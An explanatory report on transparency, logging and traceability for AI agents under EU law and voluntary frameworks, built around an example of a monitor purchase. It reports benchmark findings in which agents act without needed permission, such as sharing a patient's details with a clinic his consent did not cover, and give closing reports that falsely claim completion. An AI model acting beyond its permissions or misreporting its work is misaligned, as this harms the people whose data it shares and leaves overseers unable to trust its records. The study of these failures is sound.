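# Transparency and traceability requirements for agentic AI systems

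## What an agent run contains and who needs to see it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, usually by calling other programs. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle routine office work. An agent takes many steps while working on a task, so its final answer shows little about which sources it used, what it did or who authorised its actions. Transparency and traceability requirements therefore oblige or advise the companies that build and use agents to record what an agent does, show the relevant parts to the people concerned, and keep the record in a form that others can check. These requirements come from legislation, especially in the European Union, and from government guidance, technical standards and research proposals.

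### How an agent works

IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, notes that there is no agreed definition of an agent but gives a useful account of its parts. The model does the reasoning. Instructions in ordinary language set the agent's role and limits. Memory holds information from earlier work or from outside sources. Tools are the programs through which the agent reads and changes other systems, such as a supplier database or a mail server. Controls (access limits, automatic checks, human approvals) and software that logs what happens surround these parts.

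The parts work in a loop of planning, acting and observing. The model receives the task, its instructions and any relevant memory, and produces a next step. If the step needs a tool, the model writes a request that names the tool and gives its inputs. The surrounding software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which revises the plan and writes the next request. A tool call is one such request with its inputs and result. A run is everything from receiving the task to finishing or abandoning it. Because the model only produces text and the surrounding software carries out every call, that software can log each call as it happens.

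A tool can also be another agent. In what IMDA calls the supervisor pattern, one agent calls specialised agents to do parts of the job, and each of these sub-agents runs its own loop. A log of the first agent's calls may then show only that it delegated a task and got an answer back, not the steps the sub-agent took.

### The purchase of 40 monitors

Suppose a company uses an agent to buy office equipment. One run goes as follows.

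1. An employee tells the agent to order 40 monitors for under €8,000.
2. The agent reads quotes from three suppliers, A, B and C.
3. It searches its memory and finds a note that calls supplier B approved. The approval has lapsed.
4. It assumes that the €8,000 excludes tax. Nobody has told it so, and it does not check.
5. It picks B, at €189 a monitor, or €7,560 for the 40.
6. A sub-agent emails B's sales representative about the order.
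7. A manager reads a short summary (supplier B, 40 monitors, €7,560) and approves it.

With value added tax at 20%, the bill comes to €9,072. If the employee meant the limit to include tax, the company could pay at most about €166 a monitor before tax, and B's quote did not qualify.

IMDA warns that a mistake in one step of a run can spread and grow in later steps, such as when an invented stock figure leads to the wrong reorder. The same happens with the lapsed approval. At step 3 it is a note that anyone could check against the supplier register, but by step 7 only the supplier's name remains.

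The tax assumption, by contrast, came from an underspecified request. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when the request and the available context together do not settle which actions the user wants. If the agent had a purchasing policy under which all budgets include tax, the employee's request would be complete. Without one, the agent has to ask or guess, and there is some evidence that agents guess. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred details in research questions and gave three research agents both the original and altered versions. Most often the agents went ahead with no sign of having noticed the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on instead of asking. Answers to the altered questions met the original need less well, but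 in the two agents that cited sources, the citations supported the claims about as often as they did for the original questions.

The rates may not carry over to purchasing, because those agents are smaller or older than the best current ones and searching the literature is a different task from spending money. But the pattern closely fits step 4. Every figure in the monitor order can be accurate and well sourced even if the order fulfills a different request from the one the employee made.

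### Right result, wrong route

This run would pass a check of the result alone, because the purchase record shows 40 monitors at a total below €8,000. The result would even have been right if the employee had meant the budget to exclude tax and somebody had renewed B's approval the week before, but the agent would still have verified neither point.

Several research groups have measured how often agents reach the required outcome but break procedural rules along the way. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) uses 47 simulated cases based on the real work of patient advocates, who help people get care and equipment from insurers and clinics. As the agent took each action, software checked whether the agent had permission and evidence for it and whether the case prohibited it. Fourteen leading models reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs. In 254 of those successful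 runs (28%), the agent broke at least one procedural rule, most often by acting without a permission it needed. On the hardest cases, the share was 45%.

One of these runs resembles the monitor purchase. A patient who wanted a mobility scooter let the agent contact his primary care office. The agent later booked an evaluation at a wheelchair clinic and gave the clinic his date of birth and insurance number, citing his consent to contact the primary care office. That consent was genuine, as B's approval had once been, but it did not cover the clinic.

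A log entry showing that the agent opened the rules is also weak evidence that it followed them. Agents in the same test read a guide to obtaining consent in 76% of runs. On average across nine models, permission failures occurred in 29% of the runs where the agent read the guide and 39% of the runs where it did not.

Other tests give much higher figures. In *CXBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 120 customer-service tasks in fields such as banking, insurance and healthcare. Of the runs with the right result, 80.1% failed the check on process. In their opening example, two agents file identical disputed-transaction claims for a bank customer, but only one gives the customer a notice that US banking rules require in that case. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports procedural violations in 48 of 58 perfectly scored runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. Cao, Driouich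 and Thomas (2026) call this pattern "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. Vasudevan and colleagues cite that paper's estimate that corrupt success affects 27–78% of reported successes on τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers.

Much of the spread comes from differences in what the graders count. In CXBench, a run fails if the judge model finds any lapse, however slight. *Willful Disobedience* counts a violation when an agent writes to the user and calls a tool in the same message, which is a minor breach of the protocol. The 28% figure is probably the most useful for someone who runs a purchasing agent, because it concerns permission and evidence and because fixed rules, rather than a model, decided each grade. It comes from 47 cases on one platform, so it is not an estimate for agents in general.

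### Transparency, traceability, traces and provenance

Transparency means making information about an agent or a run available, in usable form, to someone entitled to it. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), which describes a draft standard for autonomous systems, adds that the information must be honest and must bear on the causes of the action or decision. The summary at step 7 gives correct figures but fails the second condition, because it contains nothing about why the agent chose B or how it treated tax.

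Traceability is the ability to follow a result or action back through the steps, sources and people that led to it. It depends on a trace, which is the record of one run's steps and materials: the instructions, documents, tool calls, messages and final answer. It also depends on provenance, the recorded relations between those items. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work on the subject, stresses the difference between a trace and provenance. A trace of the monitor purchase could contain all three quotes and the final order but lack the link between the €189 in the order and the line in B's quote that it came from.

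W3C's *PROV DM*, a data model from the web's technical standards body, also includes people and institutions in its definition of provenance. For supplier B, that would mean recording who granted the approval and when it expired.

A company can have traceability with very little transparency, for instance if it keeps full traces on a server that only its engineers can open. It can also publish a great deal about an agent and be unable to reconstruct a single run, because documentation describes the system (which model it uses, which tools it can call, how the developer tested it), while a run record describes one occasion. A reader of even the best manual for the purchasing agent could learn that the agent consults its memory when it compares suppliers, but not that the memory was out of date in this run.

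Both kinds of information are scarce in practice. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) for the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Ten gave users detailed traces of the agent's actions, and six showed only summarised reasoning. For many of the business products, the researchers could not tell whether anyone could monitor individual runs. They relied on published material and correspondence with developers, so some products may record more than their developers disclose.

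### Where a record comes from

Entries in a trace do not all deserve the same trust. Wang and colleagues sort them by origin. The surrounding software writes instrumented records as the run proceeds. A person or another model produces inferred records afterwards, by judging what happened. The agent supplies declared records, which are its own reports about itself. The monitor purchase could yield one of each:

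- Instrumented: a log entry showing that the agent searched its memory at step 3, with the time and the exact text of the note that came back.
- Inferred: a reviewer's later finding that the agent took the budget to exclude tax, since it compared a price before tax with the €8,000 limit.
- Declared: the agent's closing statement that it chose B because B is an approved supplier.

The log entry is the most reliable of these, but it establishes only that the agent received the note. It doesn't establish that B was approved or that the note changed the agent's choice, since evidence can support a decision without influencing it, and vice versa. Wang and colleagues conclude that more detailed logging will not reveal what a choice depended on. Someone has to work that out, for example by repeating the run without the note.

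Inferred records are only as reliable as the judgement used to make them. In the patient-advocacy test, two reviewers independently judged whether each agent's closing report presented the case as complete. Even on this seemingly simple question, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

Wang and colleagues rank declared records as the weakest. The same closing reports support this ranking, since 233 of the 717 that clearly claimed completion (32%) came from runs that had not reached every required outcome. The reasoning a model writes is also a declared record, because the model produces it, and it may not reflect what drove the action.

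### Who needs to know what

Winfield and colleagues argue that people need different information for different reasons, so transparency is not a single property that a system has or lacks. Their draft names five groups: users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. The published standard, IEEE 7001-2021, sets five levels of transparency separately for each group, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*. ISO (2025) takes a similar approach in ISO/IEC 12792, which catalogues items of information about AI systems and relates each to the aims of different readers.

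The list needs some changes for agents. The draft treats the operator as a supplier of information, but a company that rents an agent from a vendor also needs to receive information. IMDA notes that such a company may struggle to learn what the agent bases its answers on or how it stores data. When an agent pauses for permission, someone must also make a decision in the middle of the run, and the five groups do not single out that person. Six audiences matter for the monitor purchase.

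| Audience | What they need to know | In the monitor purchase |
|---|---|---|
| User | What the agent did with the request, what it assumed, how to correct it | The agent read €8,000 as a limit before tax |
| Approver | What will follow from a yes, what could go wrong, what nobody has checked | The company will pay €9,072, and B's approval needs checking |
| Outside person | That the sender is an AI agent, whom it acts for, how to reach a human | Whether the email to B's sales representative commits the company |
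| Deployer (the organisation using the agent) | What its agents do across all runs, with which permissions, and where they fail | How many other orders relied on lapsed approvals |
| Auditor | The full sequence with its sources, and grounds for trusting the record | The note as the agent read it, the supplier register on that day, the text the manager saw |
| Regulator | Whether the system and the company's controls meet the rules, with access to single runs after an incident | Whether tests covered purchasing, and whether the company can produce this run |

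No single document could do all of this. The auditor needs the whole trace, but the manager at step 7 has only a minute or two and couldn't use it. IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and clear, without long logs or raw data, but to include the risk of the action. A summary that follows this advice will leave out most of what an auditor wants. The auditor also usually works for someone other than the party that produced the trace, and so has to check whether the record is complete and unaltered, which the employee who wanted monitors seldom worries about.

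Confidentiality limits what the company can show outsiders. B's sales representative should be told that an AI agent wrote the email, but cannot count on it, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of disclosing this by default for 21 of their 30 agents. The representative should not see the quotes from A and C or the budget, because disclosing them would weaken the company's position in the next negotiation. IMDA lists biased vendor selection among the harms that agents can cause, so A and C, the losing suppliers, may reasonably want assurance that somebody can check the choice, even if they never see B's price.

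A company can meet these needs by keeping one detailed record and giving each reader a different extract from it. An extract can contain only what is in the record, so if the record does not mark the tax assumption at step 4, the manager will not find it in the summary, and the auditor will have to infer it from the arithmetic.

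## Establishing what EU law requires

The agent's purpose mainly determines whether EU law obliges the company to keep a detailed record of the monitor purchase. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, grades AI systems by the risk of their use and applies most of its duties to high-risk ones. It has no separate category for agents. In its published answers to questions about the Act, the European Commission considers the general definition of an AI system wide enough to include them, although it calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

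The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or commissions one, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A company that rents its purchasing agent from a vendor is only a deployer, while a company that builds its own is both, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The employee and the manager in the monitor purchase are neither, because they act on the company's instructions.

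### Deciding whether the use is high-risk

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk for either of two reasons. The first is that it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment. The second is that its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. A system that buys monitors for an office meets neither test.

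The answer would be the same for an agent that spent €8 million with no human approval, because independence and budget do not affect it. The Commission does weigh autonomy when it considers adding uses to Annex III. However, the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, allows it to add only uses within the annex's eight areas, and none of these covers office purchasing.

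Suppose the same company uses a second agent to screen applicants for a sales job. It works much like the first. It reads the applications, searches its memory for notes on what the company wants, ranks the candidates and sends a manager a shortlist to approve. Annex III covers recruitment, including software that filters applications or evaluates candidates, so this agent is high-risk.

An exception covers systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task or only do preparatory work for an assessment. An agent that sorts applications into folders by vacancy might qualify. But the exception never applies to a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work. Ranking candidates is a form of profiling. A provider who relies on the exception must document its assessment that the system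 qualifies before release, register the system and give the assessment to the authorities on request.

A general-purpose agent can also become high-risk after the company acquires it. If the company uses a rented purchasing agent to screen applicants, it changes the agent's intended purpose and, under Article 25, becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. If the agent takes instructions in ordinary language, one new instruction and access to a folder of applications could be enough to cause this change. So a company needs to keep track of what its staff use agents for.

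### When the high-risk duties start

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products. According to the recitals, the duties were postponed because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. The Commission had proposed to tie the start to the arrival of standards, with a latest possible date, but the final law fixes the dates.

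This postponement covers the articles on logging, instructions, human oversight, log retention and notice to affected people. It does not cover the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is part of Chapter IX (Prighter, *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*). Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a law firm's note, says that any date the amendments do not address stays the same. On a literal reading, people have therefore had this right since 2 August 2026. But the right concerns only decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a system high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Until a court or the Commission settles whether the right already applies, a company that screens applicants with an agent would be wise to make sure it can explain its rejections.

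Systems already in use get a further concession. If a provider placed at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before the start date, other units of the same type and model stay outside the high-risk duties until the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The rule suits products that are finished when they are sold, but agents keep changing as vendors swap the underlying model, rewrite the instructions and add tools. The Act does not settle which of these changes count as significant changes in design. A vendor relying on the concession should at least keep a dated record of them, because otherwise it will have trouble showing that the design has not changed significantly.

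### What the screening agent's provider and deployer must do

The table sets out the main duties and compares the two agents. The duty in the last row applies to the screening agent only if it contacts people, for example by writing to candidates.

| Duty | Who must act | Screening agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in automatic logging (Article 12) | Provider | From 2 December 2027 | No |
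| Supply instructions for use (13) | Provider | From 2 December 2027 | No |
| Make human oversight possible (14) and assign people to it (26(2)) | Provider, then deployer | From 2 December 2027 | No |
| Keep logs for at least six months (19 and 26(6)) | Both, for logs they control | From 2 December 2027 | No |
| Tell people that the system is involved in decisions about them (26(11)) | Deployer | From 2 December 2027 | No |
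| Explain a decision on request (86) | Deployer | Start date unclear | No |
| Tell people that they are dealing with AI (50(1)) | Provider | Since 2 August 2026 | Since 2 August 2026 |

**Logging.** Article 12, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* reproduces with its new dates, requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must be relevant to three purposes:

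- Identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, meaning a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or the intended purpose. If the shortlists changed in March, a log of model versions could show that somebody replaced the model that month.
- Helping the provider monitor the system after its release. The provider might track how often managers at its customers overrule the ranking.
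- Helping the deployer monitor its own use. The company might notice that the agent no longer opens attached CVs.

The Act specifies minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Those logs must contain the start and end time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified the result. For other systems, logs must cover what is relevant to the three purposes. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide for engineers, concludes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, and suggests practices such as tracing the inputs that caused unwanted behaviour.

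No clause explicitly requires logs to include an agent's tool calls. A provider could therefore log only the job applications and the final shortlist, and argue that it had complied. The argument would be weak given the purposes of the log, because nobody could use such a log to find out why the agent had begun to reject good candidates.

Article 13 requires instructions for use that cover the system as a whole rather than single runs. The provider must tell the deployer what the system is for, how accurate it is, which foreseeable circumstances create risks and how people can oversee it. Where relevant, the instructions must also describe how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the logs, which is important for agents because a raw trace may run to thousands of entries. The instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but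 only "where applicable", so this requirement doesn't oblige the provider to build that ability in.

Article 14, on human oversight, is the provision most relevant to the manager who approved the monitors. The provider must deliver the system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. A manager who received ten names with a score beside each could reject the list, but would have little basis for interpreting it. Whether that breaches the Act is uncertain, because the duty extends only as far as is "appropriate and proportionate".

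**Retention.** The provider and the deployer must each keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. If the vendor hosts the screening agent, all of the logs may be on the vendor's servers. The company then has no logs to keep and may be unable to see the vendor's. The authorities can obtain logs from the provider on a reasoned request, but the Act gives the company no similar right, so it should secure access in the contract.

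The company must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, but this notice covers only the fact that the system is used. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's official online text, also requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace.

Article 86 goes further by entitling a person affected by a decision to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the deployer based the decision on the system's output (the recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86* adds the word "mainly") and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected job application could well qualify.

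Suppose the job advertisement asked for five years' experience, and the agent assumed that this meant full-time work and excluded a candidate with eight years of part-time work. The assumption determined the outcome, just as the assumption about tax determined whether supplier B was within budget, so an honest account of the main elements would have to mention it. The company can give that account only if somebody recorded the assumption or can work it out afterwards. But the candidate has no right to the trace or to the text of the model's reasoning. Suppliers A and C have no right to an explanation at all under Article 86, because office purchasing is not in Annex III.

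### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) has required providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people, whatever its risk class, so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The requirement does not apply where this is obvious, or to some law-enforcement systems.

Paragraph 31 of the European Commission's guidelines covers any agent that can interact with the people instructing it, or with others while it carries out a task such as making a purchase or handling correspondence. Such an agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts. Often a provider cannot know in advance whether an agent will interact with a human, in which case the provider should design and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely, including a person who represents a company.

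Agents should also identify themselves to the people instructing them at every new interaction and at key steps such as authorisation, reporting and validation. The guidelines extend this to steps where the agent relies on the output of other AI systems, which is common when one agent delegates to another.

The duty doesn't apply to calls between machines if their output is not meant to reach a person. The purchasing agent doesn't have to announce itself to its sub-agent or to a supplier's price server. But a provider can't avoid the duty by delegating the conversation, because paragraph 31 expressly includes arrangements in which one agent deals with people through another.

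All of this is the Commission's reading of the law. The guidelines state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The duty to name the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, is the most open to challenge, because Article 50(1) itself requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission justifies this duty by the need for clear delegation and accountability, which is sensible policy. But a provider fined for leaving out the principal's name could fairly argue in court that the Act does not require it, while a provider that did not disclose that the agent is an AI could not make that argument.

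The guidelines' formal status is slightly unclear. The document of 20 July 2026 approves the content of a draft communication but does not adopt it. The European Commission's page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages, but does not cite a separate act of adoption. Providers can treat them as final for practical purposes, and formal adoption would not make them binding.

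### The email to supplier B

The sub-agent's email to B's sales representative falls within Article 50(1). The representative can reply and the agent can respond, which is enough for an interaction even if only one message goes each way. The email would fall outside Article 50(1) if an employee reviewed the draft and sent it as their own message, but it is not enough that someone could have reviewed it.

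The guidelines give the example of an email with an AI label at the top. A suitable first line would be "This message comes from an AI agent acting for [company name]". A signature such as "Purchasing Assistant" would fail, because people have that job title too. The European Commission also rejects notices that appear only in terms and conditions or in metadata, and bare technical statements that a system uses a language model. If B has an AI agent answering its sales inbox, the exchange might be purely between machines, but the purchasing agent cannot rely on that, since a human representative is reasonably likely to read the message.

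Under this approach, the representative learns who is buying but not whether the email commits the company to an order, which is what they most need to know. The guidelines mention digital credentials that could verify an agent's identity and authorisations, and encourage verifiable identity "to the extent feasible", but they do not require an agent to state the limits of its authority.

The duty is lighter inside the company. The exception for obvious cases is narrow and applies only when almost no doubt remains, but one of the Commission's examples is an internal assistant, used for purposes such as procurement, whose users are properly trained and know that they are using AI. The employee who asked for 40 monitors and the manager who approved them might both fit that description, in which case the provider has no duty to notify them under Article 50(1). If they don't, the agent should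 tell the manager at the approval step that the summary comes from an AI system. In either case, Article 50(1) does not require the manager to be told about the tax assumption or B's lapsed approval, because it covers disclosure that the agent is an AI system and not the quality of its work.

### When several companies stand behind one agent

The roles of provider and deployer suit a finished product that one firm sells and another uses, but an agent often involves more companies. One firm may train the model, a second build the agent, a third supply the sub-agent that writes emails, and a fourth run the supplier database. Each may hold a different part of the trace, and a fair objection is that a law built around two roles will leave nobody responsible for some of those parts.

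The Act's value-chain rules partly answer this objection. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool or service used in it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The screening agent's provider can therefore insist on receiving the sub-agent's logs. In July, the European Union made breaches of this rule subject to fines. I think this is a reasonable answer for an agent whose parts the provider chose in advance.

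Article 25(4) works less well for an agent that finds tools during a run. Nobody can sign an agreement in advance with a supplier that the agent will pick from a public directory mid-run, and free, open-source tools are exempt from the rule. A firm that supplies a component which is not itself high-risk also has no duty under the Act to keep logs, so it could delete its part of the trace after a week unless the agreement covers retention. Article 25(4) does not cover the purchasing agent, because it applies only to high-risk systems.

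When a company turns a purchasing agent into a screening agent, the original vendor must normally give it, as the new provider, technical documentation, information about known limitations and access for testing. The vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Vendors of general office agents have good reason to include such a clause, and the company would then have to meet a provider's duties without the vendor's help.

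Which authority supervises an agent's provider also depends on who made the underlying model. If the same corporate group made both, the Commission's AI Office is responsible, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and critical infrastructure. The AI Office can order access to the system, demand explanations and require the provider to retain data. If another firm made the model, national authorities usually supervise the provider. They also supervise most companies that only use an agent.

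### What the law leaves open

Even for high-risk systems, the Act does not prescribe a log format, and it lists required fields only for biometric identification. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on the high-risk requirements, including logging, and on the duties of deployers. By 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start, it must also publish guidance with a template for monitoring systems after release. The July amendments mention agentic AI only in a list of technology codes that define which systems an assessment body is competent to examine.

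The Act also contains no general duty to disclose the evidence, reasoning or assumptions behind a particular run. Article 10 does require providers of high-risk systems to attend to "the formulation of assumptions", but this covers assumptions about the data used to train and test a model, such as what a column of figures measures, rather than an agent's guess that a budget excludes tax. Articles 13, 14 and 86 may require some of this information to be disclosed for the screening agent, when an overseer has to interpret a ranking or an applicant asks for an explanation. The Act requires none of it for the purchasing agent, so a company that wants to be able to reconstruct the monitor purchase will have to decide for itself what to record.

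Technical standards could specify the log format. ISO and its partner body IEC have been working on a standard for logging in AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. The Act presumes that a high-risk system complies if it follows a harmonised European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal, or common specifications adopted by the Commission, as far as these cover the requirement in question. Publication by ISO alone would not give a company this protection. A company planning to base its logs on ISO/IEC 24970 would therefore need to check whether ISO has issued the final text and whether the Official Journal lists a European version.

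## Choosing among voluntary frameworks and proposals

A company that has to decide for itself what to record about the monitor purchase can draw on several voluntary frameworks and proposals. Singapore and Australia have published guidance on agents, the US standards institute NIST is working on agent identity and logging, and researchers have made their own proposals. The company can compare them by checking whether following each one would have revealed the tax assumption, the lapsed approval and the person responsible for the order.

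### What each proposal asks for

OpenAI's early paper on governing agentic systems (2023) recommended, among other things, making an agent's activity legible to its user, monitoring that activity automatically and making each agent attributable to someone. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) develops similar ideas in much more detail, so OpenAI's paper is now mainly of historical interest.

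Chan and colleagues assess three measures. Agent identifiers show other parties that an agent is involved. Real-time monitoring checks for problems while the agent works. Activity logs record some of the agent's inputs and outputs for later investigation. The firm that runs the agent and offers it to users would do most of the work, because it can already see those inputs and outputs. Chan and colleagues call this firm the deployer, but under EU law it would usually be the provider. For a rented purchasing agent, it is the vendor. Chan and colleagues think the measures' feasibility and side effects need more research, so they do not urge immediate adoption.

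Singapore's IMDA writes for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build them or buy them. Version 1.5 of its framework, published on 20 May 2026, takes in feedback from more than 60 companies. The advice has four dimensions:

1. Assess and limit the risks before deployment. The organisation considers what the agent can do, whether anyone can undo it, and how much the agent decides for itself, and then restricts its tools and access.
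2. Make humans accountable. The organisation divides responsibilities among its staff and vendors, requires approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regularly audits whether the approvals still work. Version 1.5 suggests tracking how often approvers overrule the agent and how fast they respond. A manager who approves every order within five seconds is probably not reading the summaries.
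3. Use technical controls. The organisation tests the agent's accuracy, tool use and adherence to policy, releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it. Version 1.5 adds advice on managing changes, since a small change to a complex system can have large effects.
4. Enable users to act responsibly. The organisation tells them what the agent may do, which data it can reach and what they remain responsible for, and trains them so that they keep the skills to oversee it.

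IMDA also distinguishes the range of actions an agent can take from its freedom to decide among them. The purchasing agent can place orders and write to outsiders, but its autonomy seems modest because a manager must approve the order. But the sub-agent emails supplier B before the manager has seen anything, so requiring approval at the payment step does not control that email.

In June 2026, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) issued its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, which addresses only government agencies and supplements an older standard that still applies. The addendum separates criteria that agencies must meet from those they should meet. Among the criteria on governance, agencies must assign human accountability for agents' decisions, maintain human oversight, and explain how the system reaches decisions. They must also monitor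 agents continuously. They should use a software layer to coordinate agents, keep agents' memory current and auditable, and run a "control tower", a central view of all their agents with audit trails.

The "must" criteria in DTA's addendum are often less strict than they look. DTA describes the addendum as best practice guidance that it expects agencies to apply, and the details under the criteria on accountability, explanation and monitoring are things that compliance "may include". For example, an agency must monitor its agents, but checking for out-of-date memory is only one suggested way to do so. The criterion on human oversight is stricter, because people must either take part in the agents' decisions or supervise them, and the agency must clearly define how agents and people coordinate. The memory criterion is only a "should", but its list of details is firmer and begins "This includes".

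*Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Vector Institute in Toronto, goes furthest towards a fixed format. It classifies what an agent could disclose and proposes a standard record for each decision, called the Minimal Explanation Packet.

NIST has not yet published a framework for agent records. Its AI Agent Standards Initiative supports US work in international standards bodies, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (CDO Magazine, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Advance Secure, Interoperable Adoption*, 2026). The NIST document most relevant to the monitor purchase is a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposes a project that would show how existing identity standards can work for agents inside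 companies and would result in a practical guide.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments and still invites more on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term the centre now uses in place of AI.

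The same term appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which NIST wrote with two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA. It sets out ten voluntary practices, including collecting and retaining evidence, securing the monitoring software itself, and notifying the government. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It covers incidents in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that compromises the operator's controls. An agent's order of monitors from a supplier whose approval had lapsed would be unlikely to qualify.

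| Question | Chan and colleagues | Singapore | Australia | Raza and colleagues | NIST's identity project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who discloses? | Vendors, tool providers, sometimes computing providers | Organisations that deploy agents | Government agencies | Whoever runs the agent | Companies that use agents internally |
| To whom? | Users, other parties to a transaction, tool providers, regulators | Users, overseers, auditors | Overseers, reviewers, auditors | Users, developers, auditors, regulators, affected people | Staff who manage access and audits |
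| System or run? | Both | Both | Both | Mainly the run | Mainly the run |
| Evidence, reasoning, tool use, assumptions? | Inputs and tool use; reasoning is optional | Actions, decisions and tool use; misreading the user is a listed risk | Reasoning and tool use; memory is a "should" | Evidence, plans and tool use; assumptions count as "beliefs" | Tool use and the origin of prompts and data |
| Who or what checks? | Tool providers can refuse unidentified agents | The organisation's own tests and audits | The agency's own monitoring and reviews | Software, before the decision takes effect | Still an open question |
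| Binding? | No | No | DTA expects agencies to apply it | No | No |

### Finding the person responsible

Three people could be responsible for the monitor order: the employee who requested it, the manager who approved it, and whoever in the company is accountable for the agent in general. Different frameworks tend to identify different people.

Chan and colleagues describe an agent identifier as a mark on an agent's output, such as a watermark on a picture or an extra header line in a request to another program. Whoever introduces identifiers has to decide which outputs carry them, who can see them, and whether they point to a particular agent or only indicate that some agent was involved. Chan and colleagues suggest that purchases may merit an identifier because of the nature of the task. B's order system could then record that an agent had placed the order for the monitors, and which agent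 it was.

The identifier can link to an agent card, which describes three things:

- The underlying system, including test results and past incidents.
- This particular agent, including its goal, tools and permissions, and whether a person or another agent created it.
- The people and firms involved, including the user, the developers and any humans with whom the agent has interacted.

A complete card would name both the employee and the manager. It would also link the sub-agent that wrote to B with the agent that called it. An investigator would then know whom to ask, although the card would not establish which person is responsible for the order.

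Those names are useful only if they are correct. If the employee gives the agent a password, the purchasing system will log every action under the employee's name, and nobody can tell afterwards which actions were the agent's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, describes such sharing as common. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, all tied to the user or system operating it. Booth and colleagues also want to link each action to the agent that took it. They ask how to tie the action to a human authorisation that nobody can later deny having given, but they have not yet answered this. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on agent identity in October.

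Even a record that reliably links an agent's action to the manager who approved it may be weak evidence that the manager considered the action. NIST warns that people who receive too many approval requests begin to click "allow" by reflex, which undermines the accountability that approvals should provide.

Australia and Singapore have the organisation assign responsibility in advance. Under DTA's mandatory criterion, a human must be accountable for an agent's decisions. DTA suggests that this should hold even when the agent decides alone over many steps, and that reviewers should be able to trace documents back to the agent's actions. IMDA extends the division of responsibilities to outside vendors and adds identity management for agents. These arrangements ensure that someone is accountable even when the log is poor. But that person may be a head of procurement who never saw a particular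 order, so the company still needs a record of who approved it.

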